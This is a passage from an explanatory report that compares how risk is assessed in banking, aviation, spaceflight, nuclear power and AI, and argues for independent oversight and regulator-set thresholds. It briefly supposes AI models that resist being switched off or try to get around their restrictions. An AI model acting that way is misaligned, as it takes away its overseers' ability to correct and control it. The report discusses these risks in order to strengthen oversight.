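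Expected shortfall is a better measure, but supervisors find it harder to check. They can test value at risk by counting how often losses exceed it, which should happen on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Expected shortfall depends on the size of the losses on about the six worst days, so there are few losses to check it against. A crisis may occur only once in decades, and if the past data contain none, both measures will be too low. Supervisors therefore also ask banks to calculate what they would lose in a severe recession, whatever its probability.

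Tests of AI models can also count failures without measuring how severe they are. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, a regulator still needs to know how bad the worst answers are. In the other 1 percent, the model might give away a little public information, or it might explain how to make a weapon.

### Feedback, independence and the worst case

The fields differ in how soon people learn that an estimate was wrong, who makes the estimate, and how much harm a mistake can do before anyone corrects it.

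| Field | When mistakes come to light | Who assesses the risk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | In trials, or after years of use | The company tests, and the regulator reviews the data | Thousands of patients harmed |
| Airliners | After an accident or a near miss | Mostly the manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision | Hundreds of deaths in each crash |
| Driverless cars | After millions of miles for injuries | Mostly the company, which must report crashes | Many crashes from one bad update |
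| Space Shuttle | After a few flights a year | NASA itself | Loss of the crew and the shuttle |
| Banks | Daily for ordinary losses, after decades for crises | The bank, with a model that supervisors approve | A worldwide recession |
| Nuclear power | After decades for meltdowns | The operator, with review by the regulator | A region evacuated for years |
| Powerful AI models | Within days for common errors, with no record for global disasters | Mostly the developer, with some outside evaluators | Possibly human extinction |

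Frequent feedback is useful only if it is good evidence about the failures that matter. Banks had 250 results a year and still missed the danger, because results from calm days were little guide to a crisis. Feedback is more useful for driverless cars, since the mistakes that cause minor injuries are often the same ones that could kill. Some AI risks are similar. The errors a hospital counts each week in AI-written medical notes probably have much in common with the rarer errors that seriously harm a patient. But the number of wrong answers a chatbot gives is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would resist being switched off.

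Where disasters are rare, near misses are the next best source of evidence. NASA had seven flights with damaged seals before *Challenger*. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely. Both warnings came in time, but too few people with the authority to act understood them. A developer is more likely to learn from a model's attempts to get around its restrictions if it records every attempt and shows the records to people outside the company.

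Assessors who profit from a low estimate of risk tend to produce one. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required too much new pilot training, so it gained from assuming that pilots would cope with MCAS. UBS's traders earned bonuses on positions that the bank's risk system classified as harmless. It is less clear how much independent assessors would have helped. The FAA told the House Transportation Committee (2020) that it delegates about 94 percent of the analysis and testing for approving aircraft to companies. Much of this work concerns routine items such as seats and galleys. Aviation became extremely safe under this system, but it worked badly for MCAS because the FAA left a new and poorly understood feature to Boeing.

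Outsiders also need access to information and the authority to act on it. The National Academies' reviewers were independent of the FAA, but the agency refused to discuss its December 2018 analysis with them. FAA officials had the authority to ground the 737 MAX but didn't know about the test pilot who had taken more than ten seconds. An outside auditor of an AI company would need both the company's internal test results and some way to delay a release.

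In other dangerous industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found this arrangement in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, while AI developers mostly set their own limits. The AI Act and SB 53 still largely leave those limits to developers, since neither sets an acceptable probability of disaster.

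Behrens and Özcan also note that such standards often arrived only after a disaster. The United States first adopted safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. After every failure described here, people could stop, investigate and try again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, NASA redesigned the boosters, and governments rescued the banks at great expense. Regulators can also learn this way from driverless cars and medical software. They could not learn from an AI disaster that humanity did not survive, and to learn from a smaller one they would first need to be able to switch the system off.
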